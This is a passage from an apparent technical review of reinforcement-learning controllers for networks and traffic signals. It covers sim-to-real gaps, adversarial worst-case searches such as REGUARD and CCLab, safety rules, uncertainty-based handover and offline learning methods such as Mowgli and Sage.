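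The trees also worked on a larger network than the one used for training. RL-CC was trained on a simulated network with a single switch, and Fuhrer and colleagues tested it on 64 computers connected by two levels of switches. They compared it with DCQCN, a conventional controller common in data centres, and with Swift, which adjusts its rate according to delay. When 4,096 flows converged on one receiver, RL-CC lost an average of 2.8 packets per flow, Swift 9.1 and DCQCN 25.7. DCQCN had slightly higher goodput than RL-CC in these many-to-one tests, but much higher latency. When all the computers sent data to one another, RL-CC had both higher goodput and lower latency than DCQCN.

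RL-CC did less well in a test of very small, 32-byte messages. It reacted too quickly to signs of congestion and reduced its rate unnecessarily, so the exchange took longer. The comparison with Swift is less certain than the one with DCQCN, because no official version of Swift was available and Fuhrer and colleagues had to write their own.

RL-CC is strong evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work on real equipment. However, the traffic came from benchmark programs, most tests lasted a minute or less, and each controller ran separately. The results do not show how RL-CC would share a link with DCQCN flows or perform over months of customer traffic. NVIDIA also had unusual advantages, since it makes the cards and trained RL-CC in its own simulator of them.

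### Isolating each gap on simulated roads

RL-CC's move to hardware changed several things at once. Al Rafi and colleagues separated the four gaps by studying traffic signals, where they could control both environments. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and deployed them in another, SUMO, which represented the real world. Before introducing any gap, they adjusted the vehicle parameters until average travel times in the two simulators differed by at most about 19 seconds. They then changed one part of the control step at a time.

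For the observation gap, they added noise to the sensors, disabled some, or shortened their range. For the action gap, they delayed each signal change by 20 to 60 seconds or prohibited certain changes. For the transition gap, they altered how vehicles accelerate and brake, as rain or snow would. For the reward gap, they scored controllers on a hidden objective, such as one that included emissions or near-collisions. They tested 33 versions of these gaps on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China, with two learned controllers and 18 remedies, in 3,760 runs.

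Delay harmed performance the most. On a network of 16 signals in Tempe, Arizona, the average journey took 76 seconds in training, and a 20-second delay added 478 seconds. A remedy called Delayed-Q reduced the added time to 20 seconds. It learns to predict how traffic will respond to signal changes already under way, then chooses its next action for the predicted traffic. It reduced the added time in all 80 combinations of network, delay and controller, even though it always assumed a 20-second delay and the actual delay was up to 60 seconds. In some cases the reduction was small, such as at a single junction in Hangzhou, where the added time fell only from 243 to 213 seconds.

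Including the delay in training was much less effective on its own. Another controller was trained with the delay but chose actions for the traffic it could currently see, and it still added 314 seconds in Tempe. Adding a pause to fix a simulator's stopped clock may therefore not be enough for a network controller, which may also need to predict the effect of its recent actions, or at least remember them. RL-CC receives its previous action as an input, which gives it some of the information that the unsuccessful controller lacked.

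The size of a gap did not predict how much a remedy would recover. Delay caused the largest losses but was among the easiest problems to correct. Remedies also reliably reduced the losses from prohibited signal changes, which were among the smallest. Failed sensors typically did less damage than any other observation problem, yet on several networks even the best remedy left traffic worse off than no remedy. An operator therefore can't decide whether a gap is worth correcting from the loss it causes alone.

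Remedies tended to do better when they estimated what had changed than when they tried to make the controller insensitive to the change. For faulty sensors, reconstructing the true reading worked better overall than training the controller on features unaffected by the fault. Lu and colleagues describe a version of the second approach for radio networks. It trains features until another program cannot tell whether they came from simulated or real measurements. The road results suggest that such features may discard information the controller needs, but Al Rafi and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern.

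Estimating the hidden weights from the scores of test policies was the only remedy for the reward gap that improved typical results. The benchmark's design also shows how hard rewards are to specify. Its original measure of fairness penalised differences in how many vehicles each approach road sent through a junction. In gridlock, hardly any vehicles got through from any direction, so a policy that caused gridlock scored better than a fair one. Al Rafi and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty for waiting.

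Al Rafi and colleagues trained each controller with only one random seed, so the results do not show how much performance would vary between training runs. For most gaps, they also reported the five versions of each remedied controller that performed best after deployment. An operator could not choose so well without deploying them all, so the reported gains are probably optimistic. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage.

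### Three ways to narrow the gap

*Domain randomisation* trains a controller on many variants of a simulator with random parameters, in the hope that it will work on the real system. Aurora's training, which drew each link's capacity and latency from a range, is a simple example. *Calibration* fits the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real system. *Fine-tuning* continues the controller's training on the real system itself.

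The next table shows a gain and a failure for randomisation and calibration in Al Rafi and colleagues' tests of the same basic controller. The figures are seconds added to the average journey.

| Remedy | Road network | Change after training | No remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Bullhead City, 1 signal | Severe sensor noise | 1,167 | 15 |
| Randomisation | Hangzhou, 16 signals | Mild sensor noise | 124 | 420 |
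| Calibration | Bullhead City, 1 signal | Rain | 2,029 | 18 |
| Calibration | Ingolstadt, 1 signal | Lightly loaded vehicles | 68 | 76 |

In the Bullhead City noise test, the untreated controller let 441 vehicles through in an hour, while the randomised one let through 1,371. A fixed timetable, which uses no sensors, would also have avoided most of the delay. Journeys under the timetable averaged 183 seconds, compared with 1,285 under the untreated controller.

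The controller trained with randomisation succeeded in Bullhead City with noise four times the maximum in its training, but failed in Hangzhou with noise well within its training range. Its training had combined noise, failed sensors and short detection ranges. One possible explanation is that it learned to rely less on its sensors, which would hurt performance where they were still fairly accurate. Controllers can also fail outside their training range, as Astraea did when it lost fairness at long RTTs.

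Calibration recovered about as much of the transition gap as randomisation did overall, but it needed 100 hour-long episodes in the environment that stood in for reality, while randomisation needed none. On a real network, that would mean 100 hours under a controller still being trained. Calibration can also correct only the parameters that a simulator already has, so adjusting capacity, latency or loss rate would not have added the pacing that Valentine and colleagues' basic simulator lacked.

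The evidence for fine-tuning is less direct, because none of these experiments continues training a finished controller on hardware. *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* recommends fine-tuning for O-RAN, either by adjusting some of a neural network's parameters or by adding new layers while leaving the earlier ones unchanged. In its experiment, an agent learned to assign radio units to shared signal processors, and its reward fell when the distribution of users changed. This result shows why a remedy might be needed, but the agent received no further training, so the experiment did not test fine-tuning. The "real" network was the training simulator with random noise added.

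Al Rafi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of a gain. Controllers trained from scratch on the true reward, in the environment that stood in for deployment, outperformed transferred controllers on every network and objective. But each needed 200 hour-long episodes, more than eight days of traffic. A less demanding method briefly retrained the transferred controller in the simulator under different reward weights and used the deployment environment only to choose among the results. It typically did worse than leaving the transferred controller unchanged. Continued learning also failed in the SafeSlice experiment, where the constrained agent could not adapt quickly to new traffic.

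### What an emulator has to assume

An emulator runs real software but imitates the network around it. Valentine and colleagues used Mininet to represent every machine in their tests on a single computer. Their emulator could reproduce only a few satellite paths at a time, so they could not test how flows from distant regions would compete across a whole constellation. Lu and colleagues warn of similar limits in mobile networks, where even detailed simulators and digital twins may miss quirks of particular equipment and interactions between controllers.

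Agreement between a simulator and an emulator is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both may rely on the same wrong assumption. Satellite operators do not publish how they route traffic or when they hand a customer's terminal over to another satellite, so Valentine and colleagues had to make assumptions about both. LeoCC, one of the satellite controllers they tested, refreshes its estimate of the path when it detects a handover. Small differences in handover duration between the simulator and the emulator were enough to change LeoCC's delay. If both had used the same wrong duration, their results might have matched and still been wrong for a real satellite link.

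## Searches for the worst conditions a controller can meet

Even a perfect emulator shows only how a controller behaves under the conditions engineers choose to run, and a rare severe failure barely changes the average across those conditions. Hè and colleagues found that the learned congestion controller Sage scored on average 1.66 per cent below the best conventional controller on ordinary network paths, but it scored 63.84 per cent below under the conditions their search singled out. If one connection in 1,000 met such conditions, the average gap would rise only from 1.66 to 1.72 per cent, a change few engineers would notice.

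### Regret

A search for the lowest reward mostly finds outages, which prove nothing about the controller. Suppose a link slows to 1 Mbps, and a learned sender delivers 0.8 Mbps where the best conventional sender delivers 0.9. On another link, with a capacity of 100 Mbps and occasional random losses, the learned sender delivers 40 Mbps and the best conventional one 95. The learned sender does far worse in absolute terms on the slow link, but only on the fast link does it waste much that it could have had. *Regret* measures this waste:

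*R*(*e*) = *J*(best reference, *e*) − *J*(learned controller, *e*)

Here *e* is a sequence of network conditions, such as the capacity, delay and loss rate in each interval, and *J* is the expected total reward under those conditions. With throughput as the reward, the regret is 0.1 on the slow link and 55 on the fast one.

### A search on two levels

REGUARD, the system that Hè and colleagues built, searches for conditions with high regret. Its outer level is a program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, that sets the conditions one interval at a time. At the inner level, Sage runs alongside BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older controller that also reacts to packet loss. Each has its own emulated link and queue, so they cannot disturb one another, but all four links change in the same way at the same moment. REGUARD scores each controller in every interval by

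0.60 × (delivery rate / capacity) + 0.25 × (base RTT / current RTT) − 0.15 × (loss / capacity)

and rewards the outer program with the best conventional total minus Sage's total. Cutting the link off would therefore earn the outer program almost nothing, because all four controllers would do badly. Operators can also restrict the search to conditions they consider realistic, for example by capping the loss rate or the speed at which capacity changes.

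For Park, a learned load balancer, the outer program sets each job's arrival time and size. The references are three simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest. For Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming, the outer program sets the bandwidth for each chunk. The reference is an exhaustive search over bitrate combinations for the next few chunks, using the bandwidth that each chunk will actually get. With six bitrates and five chunks, it would try 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Future bandwidth is unavailable to a real player, so Pensieve's regret reflects this missing information as well as bad decisions.

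### What the guarantee covers

Hè and colleagues prove that the conditions their search returns are close to the worst ones, up to two errors:

*R*(found) ≥ *R*(worst) − ε − δ

The first error, ε, is the amount by which the outer search falls short of the largest regret it could have measured. The second, δ, is the amount by which the reference falls short of the best available policy under the worst conditions. Both errors can only make the measured regret too low, so if a search measures a regret of 60 and the errors are at most 5 and 10, the true worst case lies between 60 and 75.

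However, nobody has measured either error, ε or δ. The theorem assumes that the outer search comes within ε of the maximum, but Hè and colleagues say they do not claim this for any particular learning algorithm. The size of δ depends on which policies count as available. It is zero if they are only BBR, Cubic and NewReno, since one can run all three and take the best, but it is unknown if they include any conceivable sender. An operator can therefore trust the measured gap as a minimum but has no firm maximum.

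Emulated results vary from run to run, so a search that keeps the largest of many gaps will tend to keep some that were large by chance. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the highest-scoring conditions was a poor choice for this reason in *AdvNet*, a similar search aimed at conventional controllers. They reserve part of their testing time for choosing among the candidates after the search ends.

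### How the three controllers failed

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses they found as 43 to 64 per cent across Pensieve, Sage and Park. The range runs from Park's average gap of 43.5 per cent to Sage's of 63.8. Park's gap is in completion time and reached 203.8 per cent in the worst case, so it appears to measure extra time rather than a lost share of performance. The detailed results give Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale as 4.84, against 1.09 in normal conditions, which makes it more than 5,000 times as large as the normal gap.

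On a fast link with intermittent packet loss, Sage achieved 94 per cent less throughput than BBR. Sage slowed down sharply in response to the losses, while BBR kept the link nearly full. In another test, link capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. Sage took 9.15 seconds to regain half of its former window, while BBR regained half of its own within 50 milliseconds.

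BBR's quick recovery may have had a drawback. Its window averaged 1,097 packets over the first second after the drop, which would take about two and a half seconds to send at 5 Mbps. If BBR filled the window while capacity was still low, it would have built a long queue. The evidence against Sage is clearer after the longest slow period, when capacity returned to 150 Mbps. BBR's window then passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

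Park had a mild tendency to send jobs to slow servers. The search found a mixture of large and small jobs that made this tendency much stronger. Under these workloads, Park sent 76.3 per cent of jobs to a single slow server, compared with 5.6 per cent normally, although at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of its decisions.

Pensieve requested bitrates that were too high when bandwidth was scarce. In the most extreme case, it chose 4,300 kbps on a link carrying 1 kbps, where the reference chose 300 kbps. At that speed, four seconds of video would take 20 minutes to download at the lower bitrate and nearly five hours at the higher one, and no viewer would wait for either. But the reward subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalling, so the difference would add almost 69,000 points of regret. A search for high regret can therefore still select outages when the penalty has no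 upper limit, and such cases may account for some of Pensieve's very large gap.

### Rules that override risky actions

REGUARD also uses the reference controllers to correct the learned one. In the high-regret conditions, it compares each of the learned controller's decisions with theirs and labels the decision "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". It then looks for simple combinations of measurements that predict the label. One rule for Sage applies when loss is among the highest 5 per cent of normal values, RTT among the lowest quarter and delivery rate among the lowest tenth. Heavy loss without a long queue suggests that Sage has already slowed down too much, so the rule's label is "push harder".

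When a rule applies, REGUARD raises or lowers Sage's action by a fixed amount. For Pensieve and Park, it excludes the risky bitrates or servers and picks the one the learned controller ranks highest among the rest. When no rule applies, the learned controller's action is unchanged. The conventional controllers do not run during service. Checking the rules raised Sage's computing time from 41 per cent of its 10-millisecond decision interval to at most about 50 per cent.

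In worst-case test conditions, the first set of rules closed 85.0 per cent of Pensieve's gap, 80.0 per cent of Sage's and 79.1 per cent of Park's. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and added any new failures to the data from which they learned the rules. Sage's average gap fell from 63.8 per cent to 15.3 after one round and 3.8 after two, and a third round barely changed it. These repeated searches are stronger evidence than the first test because the outer program could search for ways around the rules.

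Training the controllers further on the conditions where they failed, instead of adding rules, made them perform worse in normal conditions, whereas the rules slightly improved performance there. Retraining increased the gap in normal conditions by up to 24 per cent for Pensieve and 81 per cent for Park. It made the gap about 15 times as large for Sage, which would turn 1.66 per cent into roughly 25 per cent. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that makes Sage send more aggressively on lossy links also changes what it does on ordinary ones, while a rule changes its behaviour only in situations that match the rule.

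As a side effect, the rules may harm other senders. Hè and colleagues left competing flows to future work, so neither the search nor the score accounts for this harm. A rule that makes Sage behave more like BBR may help Sage's user by taking bandwidth from Cubic, as BBRv3 did in shared-link tests by Mazilu and colleagues.

### Proofs during training

Another way to prevent bad reactions is to check for them during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) does this for a controller now called Canopy, which is based on Orca. Orca's neural network multiplies the congestion window that Cubic suggests by 2^(2*a*), where *a* lies between −1 and 1, so it can cut the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. On one test link with a short queue, Cubic suggested more than 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly brought the window below 50 and left much of the capacity unused. On another, random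 errors of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay made Orca keep its window too small.

During Canopy's training, a program called a verifier takes a range of possible measurements and calculates a range of actions certain to include every action the neural network could take in response. It compares this with the range an engineer permits, such as any action that does not enlarge the window when the queue is long. Suppose the permitted actions run from −1 to 0 and the calculated ones from −0.6 to 0.4. The part above 0 lowers the training reward, so training pushes the network to shrink it. Once the calculated range lies inside the permitted one, the calculation proves that the network will take a permitted action for every measurement in the range, including those that never occurred in training.

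Yang and colleagues report that a version trained this way cut the 95th percentile of queueing delay by up to 78 per cent compared with Orca, with similar link use. The proofs cover large parts, but not all, of the range of measurements. They concern how the controller responds to what it measures and do not guarantee a minimum throughput over the following minute, because throughput also depends on the network.

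### A more favourable verdict

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CCLab* that learned controllers are generally more robust than conventional ones. Like REGUARD, CCLab trains one program to make conditions difficult for another. It varies only the link's capacity, between 1 and 96 Mbps, and limits the average change between successive steps to 48 Mbps. It rewards the first program for lowering *utilisation*, the share of capacity that the sender uses, and penalises it if queueing delay falls below the sender's usual level. Without this penalty, the program could be rewarded when the sender used less of the link only to keep the queue short, which need not be a fault.

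Chen and colleagues searched separately for conditions in which each of six controllers performed badly, then ran all six on the worst conditions found for each. The controllers were Orca, Canopy and four conventional ones: Cubic, Vegas (which slows down when delay rises), Illinois (which responds to both loss and delay) and LP (which yields to other traffic at early signs of congestion). The table compares each controller's utilisation under random capacity changes with its lowest utilisation in the six adverse cases. The last column, calculated from the same results, is closer to regret. It gives the largest gap between each controller's utilisation and that of the best controller in the same adverse case.

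| Controller | Random changes (%) | Worst adverse case (%) | Fall (points) | Largest gap to the best controller (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 75.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| LP | 85.6 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

Orca lost 12 points and Canopy lost 7, while the conventional controllers lost 17 to 30. LP lost the most, partly because it was designed to give way early. In the last column the learned controllers still do well, but Orca's advantage over Illinois almost disappears. In the case aimed at Orca, Orca used 85.5 per cent of the link, while Cubic used 95.4 per cent with a shorter queue. Orca could clearly have done better in that case, which a comparison with its own usual performance does not show.

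Chen and colleagues also retrained Orca on a mixture that included adverse examples. When one training example in five was adverse, utilisation in the case aimed at Orca rose from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent. Under random changes it fell from 95.6 per cent, but they report the new figure as both 94.7 and 90.8. When half the examples were adverse, utilisation under random changes fell to 69.6 per cent, and at four-fifths it fell to 33.7. Retraining can therefore help if difficult cases remain a small part of the mixture, but too many cause the kind of damage that Hè and colleagues observed.

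In a further CCLab test, errors of up to 5 per cent in the lowest RTT, chosen to do as much harm as possible, reduced Orca's average utilisation only from 81.4 to 80.5 per cent. With errors of up to 50 per cent, Orca's utilisation fell by about 8 points, Canopy's by 3, BBR's by 15 and Vegas's by 11. The small effect of the 5 per cent errors seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that small measurement errors disrupt Orca, but the two tests altered different measurements. Chen and colleagues also report an average over 14 sets of conditions, while Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with one of several sets that they built by hand. Orca could fail badly in one of the 14 without changing the average much.

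### Why the searches disagree

The two studies reached their verdicts on different controllers. REGUARD tested Sage, which learned from recordings of conventional controllers, while CCLab tested Orca and Canopy, which both correct Cubic's choices. Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controllers' robustness to changing their windows quickly, and often drastically, to follow the available capacity. Sage failed because it did not adjust its window this way. CCLab's capacity tests also did not include BBR, the reference that exposed Sage's worst failure.

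CCLab and REGUARD also permit different disturbances. CCLab keeps the link's delay at 10 milliseconds and adds no random loss, so it could not have produced the losses behind Sage's 94 per cent shortfall. Loss cannot fully explain that shortfall, because Sage also recovered slowly after capacity fell. REGUARD's conditions seem harsher in general. Even random conditions from its permitted range left Sage 40.7 per cent behind the best reference, while Orca still used 95.6 per cent of the link under CCLab's random changes.

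CCLab's main figures measure how far a controller's performance falls below its own normal level, so a controller that is always mediocre can look robust. REGUARD measures how far performance falls below that of the best alternative, but it searches only for the learned controller's weaknesses. Conventional controllers have such weaknesses too. Ahmed and colleagues compared 17 Linux controllers with one another on two measures and found adverse conditions for 448 of the 544 pairings. In a separate test of BBR's versions, they found conditions in which version 1 achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3. A search for BBR's weaknesses that included Sage among the reference controllers might find a gap as large as the one found for Sage.

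The metrics are a smaller difference. CCLab's figures are percentage points of utilisation, while REGUARD's are relative losses in a score that also counts delay and packet loss. The change of units explains little, since a fall from 95 to 83 per cent utilisation is 12 points, or 12.6 per cent in relative terms. A sender that keeps the link full by maintaining a long queue would do well on utilisation but lose points for delay in REGUARD's score.

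One experiment could settle the matter by running Sage, Orca, Canopy, BBR, Cubic and Illinois in the same emulator with the same limits on capacity, delay and loss. Researchers would search for each controller's worst conditions for the same length of time, using the best of the other five as the reference, and rerun those conditions several times. They would report both regret and the fall from normal performance. Running the experiment once with only capacity changes and once with loss and delay added would show whether the added disturbances matter. If Orca collapsed only when loss was added, CCLab's limits would explain its favourable result for Orca. If Sage collapsed in both versions and Orca in neither, the difference would come from the controllers themselves. Detecting harm to other flows, including Orca's unfairness towards copies of itself, would require a third version with a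 competing flow.

### Handing over control when the model is unsure

REGUARD's rules cover only the kinds of situation that its search produced. A more general safeguard is to hand control to a conventional method whenever the learned controller faces unfamiliar conditions. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on a simulated electricity distribution network, where a learned controller manages generators, batteries and voltage equipment.

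Zhang trained several neural networks to predict the range of returns that an action might bring, and measured how far their predictions differ from the average prediction. In a simplified case where each of three networks predicts a single number, predictions of 10, 10 and 10 give an uncertainty of zero. Predictions of −20, 10 and 40 also average 10, but their uncertainty is 600, the average squared distance from 10. This *model uncertainty* is different from ordinary randomness. If all three networks predict the same wide range of returns, the return is hard to predict but the model uncertainty is zero.

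When model uncertainty exceeds a threshold, an optimiser takes over and calculates the lowest-cost action that keeps the network within its current limits. To set the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference policy and decided what fraction of them the system could miss. The table gives the results for new episodes. The learned controller incurs excess cost from voltage violations, overloads and similar failures, and the harm avoided is the share of that cost removed by handing control to the optimiser.

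| Permitted misses | Episodes handed over | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The stricter setting hands over another 14 per cent of all episodes and halves the remaining harm, from 12 to 6 per cent. The uncertainty measure is better than random selection, since handing over 61.5 per cent of episodes at random would avoid only about 61.5 per cent of the harm, even with a perfect optimiser. But an operator who hands over three-quarters of episodes gets little from the learned controller. The hand-over rate might be much lower in ordinary service, because the tests deliberately included many abnormal conditions.

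Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs recognised abnormal episodes about as well as model uncertainty did, but their scores had almost no positive correlation with the harm that followed. Model uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so a detector that treats them all alike will cause unnecessary handovers.

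If all the neural networks learned in a simulator where handovers between cells have no drawbacks, they may all recommend too many, and model uncertainty will stay low because they agree. A congestion controller would also lack an equivalent of Zhang's optimiser, which is given the electricity network's structure and limits. It would have to fall back on something like Cubic or BBR, which also perform badly in some conditions, and a sender cannot check in advance whether it has just met those conditions.

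## Studies of controllers trained on recorded data

Operators often record what a conventional controller measured, which actions it took and what happened next. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a new controller from such a log alone, so no user suffers from the mistakes a learner makes early in training. Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mowgli*, measured the harm this avoids by training a video-call controller by trial and error on a test network. A conventional controller took over when a call overloaded the link, but 62 per cent of calls during training still had a lower bitrate than under the conventional controller, and 43 per cent froze more.

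### Why an untried action can look best

To improve on the old controller, the learner must estimate the results of actions missing from the log, and it cannot test its estimates. An invented example uses the reward from *Mowgli*:

2 × (throughput / 6) − RTT − loss

Throughput is in Mbps, RTT in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets lost. On a 2 Mbps link with an RTT of 0.1 seconds when the queue is empty, the old controller has sent at 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 Mbps and received rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that extends this straight line to 3 Mbps predicts a reward of 0.9. At that rate, the link would deliver only 2 Mbps and drop a third of the packets, and a full queue of 50 packets, each of 1,500 bytes, would add 0.3 seconds of delay. The true reward would be 0.67 − 0.4 − 0.33, or about −0.07, so the learner ranks the worst of the four rates highest. Sending at 3 Mbps once would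 reveal the mistake, but the log contains no data for rates above 1.8 Mbps.

The error also spreads to earlier decisions. *Q-learning*, the basis of many offline methods, estimates an action's value as its reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose an action earns 0.3 and leads to the state just described, with γ = 0.9. If the sender then uses the best logged rate, the action's value over these two steps is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. The learner instead uses the highest estimate, 0.9, and calculates 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11.

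Estimates that are right on average cause the same problem. Suppose the log omits ten actions with a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently as likely to be 0.2 too high as 0.2 too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 1,023 in 1,024, so a controller that chooses the highest of the ten estimates will almost always choose one that is 0.2 too high.

*Conservative Q-Learning* counters this by adding a penalty to the training error:

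α × (average estimated value of the new policy's actions − average estimated value of the logged actions)

Training reduces this difference, which lowers the estimates for actions that the new policy favours but the log lacks. In the example, the sender would return to 1.8 Mbps once the estimate for 3 Mbps fell below 0.5. The penalty might also deter it from sending at 2 Mbps, which would actually earn 0.57. *Implicit Q-Learning*, which Lu and colleagues also describe, learns mainly from the logged actions and does not search the others for the highest value. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) finds that Conservative Q-Learning is more robust than methods that treat control as sequence prediction in a simulated mobile network with random fading, noise and user movement.

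### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Vannella and colleagues used *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* to train a controller for antenna tilt. The method counts how often each action appears in the log for each state, and classes an action as rare if its count is below a threshold. The new policy takes rare actions with the same probability as the old policy, and gives all the remaining probability to the common action with the highest estimated value.

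For example, suppose that in some state the old policy tilts the antenna down with probability 0.1, leaves it alone with probability 0.6 and tilts it up with probability 0.3. The log has too few examples of tilting down. The learner estimates values of 5 for tilting down, 1 for no change and 2 for tilting up, and the 5 is badly wrong. Ordinary Q-learning would value the state at 5 and always tilt down. With the restriction, the new policy keeps the old probability of 0.1 for tilting down and tilts up with probability 0.9, so the state's estimated value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3.

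Vannella and colleagues tested this in their simulated city network of 21 cells and 2,000 users. They recorded up to 500 decisions from each of two old policies, a set of rules that operators already use on real networks and a reinforcement learner stopped early in its training. The table gives the rewards for logs of 100 decisions, averaged over 20 runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average reward | Average in the worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
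|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| Learned from the rules' log | −0.151 | −0.224 | −0.295 |
| Partly trained learner | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| Learned from that learner's log | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

The policy learned from the rules' log closed 87 per cent of the gap between the rules and the best policy found, and the policy learned from the partly trained learner's log closed 26 per cent. Both improved on the old policies on average, in the worst runs and in the worst cell. Logs of only 50 decisions were enough for some improvement.

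Inconsistencies make these results hard to check. The published table omits the minus sign from the learned policy's worst-cell reward, and the value as printed would beat the best policy's. The table also lists a threshold of 100 for the 87 per cent result, while the text gives 10. If the threshold applies to ordinary counts, a value of 100 would make practically every action in a log of 100 decisions rare, and the learner would just copy the rules.

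However, measurements such as coverage vary continuously, so exact states seldom recur. Vannella and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a sum of distances to the logged states. As printed, their formula gives distant records more weight than close ones, so an action could be treated as well tested because all its examples came from quite different states. This may be a misprint, but the method's safety depends on this sum.

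The threshold also mattered greatly when the log came from the rules, which nearly always choose the same action in the same state. The reward in the worst cell was especially unstable. In a simulator, engineers can try ten thresholds and keep the best, but on a real network they would have to deploy a controller to test each one. All these tests ran in a static simulation, and Vannella and colleagues left more realistic tests to future work.

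### Learning from thirteen controllers

A log is more informative if several controllers have faced the same conditions. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, created such a log to train Sage. They ran 13 conventional controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic, Vegas and BBRv2, in more than 1,000 emulated environments and collected over 60 million data points. Each record contains 69 measurements and an action, the ratio of the new congestion window to the previous one. This ratio lets the learner compare a controller that adds one packet at a time with one that halves its window.

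When a flow had the link to itself, the reward increased with throughput and decreased with loss and delay. When it shared the link with Cubic, the reward was

exp(−8(*x* − 1)²)

where *x* is the flow's throughput divided by its fair share. It equals 1 for a fair split and falls to 0.14 if the flow gets either half or one and a half times its share. Unlike Aurora's reward, it therefore penalises taking too much.

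Sage learns by *critic-regularised regression*, a weighted form of copying. One neural network estimates the value of each logged action. A second learns to reproduce the logged actions, with each weighted by exp(*A*), where *A* is the action's estimated value minus the average for actions the current policy would take. An action with *A* = 1 has about seven times as much influence as one with *A* = −1 (weights of 2.72 and 0.37). Sage therefore stays close to the logged actions but favours those that seem to have worked.

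A controller that copied all 13 controllers without weighting did much worse than Sage. Yen and colleagues counted a controller as a winner in an environment if it scored within 10 per cent of the best. Sage won in about 40 per cent of environments, both alone and against Cubic. The copy won in 1.2 per cent alone and in none against Cubic. Small copying errors lead to states that none of the 13 controllers encountered, where the copy has no example to follow. A reinforcement learner trained by trial and error with Sage's measurements and rewards won in 50 per cent of environments against Cubic but only 4 per cent alone.

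These scores come from the environments that supplied the log. Yen and colleagues also tested Sage between servers on the internet, where it used about 20 per cent more capacity than BBRv2 on intercontinental paths. Sage did worse when they retrained it on the same number of data points from only Vegas and Cubic, the top performers in the two kinds of test. Records of weaker controllers helped because they contained the results of more kinds of action.

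The choice of environments may explain some of Sage's later failures. Yen and colleagues mainly varied capacity, delay, buffer size and the presence of Cubic. They do not list random loss among these settings, and Hè and colleagues found Sage 94 per cent behind BBR on a link with intermittent loss. The only competition in the log was between two flows, which fits the explanation Mazilu and colleagues suggested for Sage's aggression towards larger numbers of Cubic flows. Sage did well in Yen and colleagues' own tests with three and seven Cubic flows, but those tests used a single capacity, RTT and buffer size.

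### Learning from a single controller

Most operators run one controller and have only its logs. Agarwal and colleagues designed Mowgli for this case. It learns from logs of Google Congestion Control (GCC), the usual rule-based controller for video calls, which sets a target bitrate many times a second. GCC tends to make the right change too late, so its logs contain suitable actions at the wrong times. In one recording it took 3 seconds to follow a drop in bandwidth, and in another 40 seconds to follow a rise.

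Agarwal and colleagues built an idealised controller to estimate the gains possible from timing actions better. It knew the bandwidth in advance but could use only the actions in each GCC log. It raised the average bitrate by 19 per cent and cut freezes by 80 per cent.

Mowgli combines Conservative Q-Learning with a model of the whole range of possible returns, because the same bitrate in the same measured state can lead to different results when the network changes. Agarwal and colleagues had no access to a commercial service, so they recorded GCC on their own emulated network. Training and testing together used 87 hours of real bandwidth traces. On unseen traces, Mowgli increased bitrates by 15 to 39 per cent over GCC, depending on the percentile, and reduced freeze rates by 60 to 100 per cent. At the 90th percentile, calls froze for 7.1 per cent of the time under GCC, 2.9 per cent under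 Mowgli and 2.4 per cent under a controller trained by trial and error.

Removing the conservative penalty raised Mowgli's 90th-percentile freeze rate 11.3-fold, to nearly a third of the call. This is direct evidence that falsely high estimates can ruin a network controller. Strengthening the penalty reduced freezes further but lowered bitrates by 35 to 72 per cent. Sage's learning method did slightly worse than GCC when trained on the same logs. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the method needs more alternatives than a single controller's logs contain.

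The penalty did not protect calls on unfamiliar networks. On wired and 3G networks, Mowgli trained on LTE and 5G logs had a median bitrate 46 per cent lower than a version trained on wired and 3G logs. Its 75th-percentile freeze rate was 40 times as high, at about 31 per cent. When the version trained on wired and 3G logs ran on LTE and 5G networks, the median bitrate fell by only 1.8 per cent. GCC's average bitrate was 1.6 Mbps higher in the LTE and 5G logs, so a controller trained on them probably learned to send at rates that slower links cannot carry. Training on both sets of logs largely solved the problem.

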